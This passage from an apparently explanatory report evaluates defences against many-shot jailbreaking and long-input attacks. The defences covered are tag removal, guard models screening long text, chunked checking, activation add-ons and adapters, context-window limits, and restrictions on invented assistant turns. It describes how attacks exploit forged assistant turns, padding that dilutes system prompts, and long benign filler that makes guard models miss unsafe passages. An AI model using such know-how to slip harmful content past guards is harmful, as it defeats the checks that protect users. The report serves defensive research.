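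| Test set | Slope, tags removed | Slope, both | Resistance, tags removed | Resistance, fine-tuned | Resistance, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests 1 | −0.022 | −0.013 | −0.06 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Harmful requests 2 | −0.003 | +0.003 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Harmful requests 3 | −0.007 | +0.001 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Insults | −0.013 | +0.005 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.39 |

Removing the tags eliminated jailbreaks on three of the four sets, even without fine-tuning. It also flattened the slope on all three sets of harmful requests, though not on the insults. Adding tag removal to fine-tuning raised resistance slightly on three sets, but the practical benefit is hard to see because fine-tuning alone had already cut inappropriate replies to 4% or less.

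These results seem to conflict with the earlier tests on Claude 2.0, where changing the labels made the attack slightly stronger. Those tests used insults, for which both teams found that new labels left the slope of the curve about the same, though they disagree about its height. Llama's standard tags are special tokens, while the sample prompts for Claude used ordinary words, so removing Llama's tags may have removed a stronger cue.

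A model can work out who is speaking without the tags because one speaker asks questions, the other answers them, and the turns alternate. When Anil and colleagues replaced the labels with unrelated words, they also tried starting the conversation with the assistant's turn, an unfamiliar order for the model. Its activations initially matched the labels to the wrong speakers, but matched them to the right ones as the conversation continued. The model must therefore have used what the speakers said as well as the order of the turns, and a long attack gives it plenty of text to learn from.

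Removing tags takes little compute and should rarely inconvenience users, except developers who paste in raw prompts to debug them. But it only cleans the user's text, so it doesn't help if an API lets customers submit assistant turns separately. The platform itself then adds the genuine tags to an invented conversation.

### Guard models on long inputs

Guard models are mostly trained and tested on short text. *LongGuard* tested 13 open guard models on longer text. Two of them were run at both a strict and a loose setting, giving 15 sets of results.

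Each test hid a short passage, already labelled safe or unsafe, in Wikipedia text that some of the same guard models had screened for harmful content. The total length ranged from 256 to 32,768 words, so the longest inputs were probably more than 40,000 tokens.

Recall is the share of safe or unsafe passages that a guard labels correctly. Average recall of unsafe passages fell by 50.12 percentage points from the shortest inputs to the longest. The paper's text reports that recall of safe passages fell by 1.30 points, but the figures in its table average to a rise of 1.30 points. The table below shows five of the models.

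| Guard model | Unsafe recall, 256 words | Unsafe recall, 32,768 words | Safe recall, 256 words | Safe recall, 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4% | 0.1% | 83.8% | 56.9% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 41.5% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 100.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1% | 14.5% | 92.1% | 98.3% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.9% | 50.3% | 67.2% | 77.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 83.7% | 68.9% | 81.1% | 79.9% |

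Most of the guards became more likely to call everything safe. ShieldGemma called every passage safe at the longest length, which gave it perfect recall of safe text but made it useless as a guard. WildGuard got worse on both safe and unsafe passages, partly because about 40% of its outputs at that length contained no readable verdict, which the team counted as wrong. A platform could block any text that gets no readable verdict, but it would then block many harmless documents too.

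### Separating dilution from length

As the Wikipedia text grew, the input got longer and the unsafe passage became a smaller part of it. To separate the two effects, the researchers ran a second test in which they filled the input with copies of the unsafe passage, so that it still grew but all of it was unsafe.

With Wikipedia text, average recall across the 13 models fell from 76.0% to 25.1%. With repeated passages, it fell only from 85.4% to 67.5%. The team concludes that dilution causes most of the decline and length causes a smaller part. But the repeated copies gave the guards more chances to detect the problem, so the test may underestimate the effect of length.

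*LongGuard* also measured attention directly, which the padding studies of main models had not done. In six guards, the share of attention on the unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 as the text grew 128-fold. Showing the guards only the unsafe passage raised recall from 47.8% to 70.2%. Showing them the same amount of random filler lowered it to 24.0%, so shortening the input helped only when it kept the relevant part.

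The team then identified the attention heads that focused most consistently on the unsafe passage and made them attend to it up to eight times as strongly. Recall rose by 6.4 points, while the same change to randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. Attention in these heads therefore contributes to the failure, but the modest gain suggests it is not the only cause.

The six guards' average recall on many-shot prompts fell from 93.3% to 39.4% as the prompts became 16 times longer, even though these prompts should suffer less from dilution because harmful exchanges make up most of their text. Recall fell partly because one guard, YuFeng-XGuard, gave no readable verdict on 88.1% of the many-shot prompts. It followed the pattern in the demonstrations instead of classifying the prompts. Guard models are language models that also learn from context, so a long attack can disrupt the guard as well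 as the model it protects.

### Checking text in pieces

The main remedy in *LongGuard* is to split a long text into pieces of 64 to 512 words, check each one separately and flag the whole text if any piece looks unsafe. A harmful passage then makes up a much larger share of what the guard reads at once. The system first checks the whole text and splits it only if the guard calls it safe. The size of the pieces depends on the length of the text and whether it is a prompt or a response.

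The researchers scored the guards with F1, which rewards catching unsafe text and penalises false alarms. On their own test, the average F1 score of six guards fell from 82.7 on the shortest inputs to 40.2 on the longest without splitting, but only from 85.0 to 79.4 with it. All six also caught every prompt in the many-shot test, but that test contained no harmless prompts, so a guard that flagged everything would have scored just as well.

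False alarms are the main risk of splitting. A 32,768-word document splits into 128 pieces of 256 words. If a guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless pieces, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 72% of harmless documents of that length. The improved F1 scores suggest that false alarms did not cancel out the benefit in these tests. In ordinary use, though, harmful text is probably much rarer than in a benchmark, so a larger share of the alarms would be false.

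Splitting also takes more computation, because the guard processes every apparently safe text at least twice. A method that needs less computation sharpens the selected attention heads, so that each concentrates more on the tokens to which it already gives the most weight. Across five test sets, this raised the six guards' average score by 12.56 points, compared with 21.79 for splitting. Splitting may also miss a harmful aim that is spread across a document, as in the tests by Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, because each piece may look harmless by itself.

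These results come from open guard models, so they don't show how well commercial systems such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers handle long inputs. Classifiers of this kind flag dangerous exchanges and end them, as Lowet and Kurzeja explain in *Constitutional Adapters* (2026). A false alarm can therefore end a harmless conversation. Lowet and Kurzeja looked for a defence that would make the model behave better without ending the conversation.

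### Interventions at every token

Lowet and Kurzeja built small add-ons that change how a model processes every token. They had Claude Opus 5 write about 18,000 documents in which AI characters in difficult situations act on the values Anthropic sets out for its models in Claude's constitution. Another set of about the same size drew on a handbook about careful work that had no ethical content. They trained one add-on on each set, then subtracted the handbook add-on from the constitution add-on to cancel the effects of style and format and keep the effect of the values.

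One version of the add-on changes the model's activations. The other is a low-rank adapter, a small set of changes to the weights. The adapter is not strictly outside the weights, but the host can attach it, remove it or change its strength without retraining the model.

The researchers tested the effect of length on Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, by putting passages from public-domain books between a protective system prompt and a known jailbreak. Without this padding, the system prompt worked about as well as the add-ons. As the padding grew, the system prompt lost its effect and eventually made the model less safe than it was with the same padding and no system prompt. The add-ons remained effective, as did a simpler intervention that pushes the model's activations towards refusal.

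Lowet and Kurzeja suggest that the system prompt works through attention, which weakens as the prompt gets further from the request, while the add-ons act on every token regardless of distance. This fits the results of Kim and colleagues, whose hostile opening instructions also tended to lose influence at middle lengths. Weakening attention doesn't explain why the protective prompt became worse than having no prompt.

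Distance may also help explain why the warnings worked so well on Claude 2.0. One warning came after the final question, so extra demonstrations could not move it further from the model's answer. Developers who rely on a system prompt could repeat its main rule after the user's text, although neither team tested a closing warning by itself.

A defence that resists padding may not resist demonstrations, and the main tests of the add-ons did not include many-shot jailbreaking. In Bigelow and colleagues' formula, a constant push on the activations works like a change in the model's prior, so enough demonstrations can still overcome it. The activation add-on varies its push from token to token, so the formula may not apply to it. The add-ons did help against attacks spread over several turns, where the subtracted versions raised the defence's success rate by about 30 percentage points.

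At the standard strength, subtracting the add-ons raised the model's refusal rate on harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points. It also made the model worse at coding and using tools, but had little effect on its general knowledge or maths. A host could limit these side effects by raising the strength only for suspicious sessions. The evidence comes from models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the effects were somewhat smaller and less consistent in the other three model families.

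### Shorter context windows

In the announcement, Anil and colleagues say that shortening the context window is the simplest way to prevent many-shot jailbreaking entirely, but they preferred to look for a solution that kept the benefits of long inputs for users.

To prevent these jailbreaks, the context window would have to be very short. Claude 2.0 answered at most 1.2% of harmful requests in any category after eight demonstrations, but eight demonstrations take up only about 2,700 tokens, less than the standard GPT-3.5 Turbo window of early 2023. Even a window that small would hold dozens of brief yes-or-no demonstrations.

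A window of 2,700 tokens would rule out most of the uses that long context made possible, such as translating Kalamang from a grammar book or reviewing a codebase. A higher limit would allow more of these uses but also the attack. For example, a 32,000-token window holds about 94 demonstrations of the length used in the Claude 2.0 tests, and that model answered between 14% and 37% of harmful requests after 64 demonstrations.

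Instead of capping input length for everyone, developers could reserve the longest inputs for customers they have vetted. Newcomers and people who want to use the service anonymously would still be limited to shorter inputs. A length limit of any kind would not stop attacks that work in short conversations.

### Limits on who may write assistant turns

An API could refuse invented assistant turns by storing each conversation on the provider's servers and accepting only assistant turns that the provider's own model had written. ChatGPT and Claude.ai did this in 2024.

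Preventing developers from writing assistant turns would inconvenience many of them. They use these turns to show a model the format they want, restore saved conversations, or continue a conversation that began with another company's model. Some could put their examples in the system prompt instead, but they would lose the realistic dialogue format. Customers who don't want a provider to store their conversations would also object, although the provider could attach a digital signature to each reply and let customers keep the text themselves.

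Such a rule wouldn't stop someone from writing an invented conversation as plain text inside a single user message. The attacker would then have to use made-up labels, which stopped the attack in only some of the tests described above. The rule would also have no effect on open models, because anyone who runs one controls the whole prompt, including the assistant's turns.
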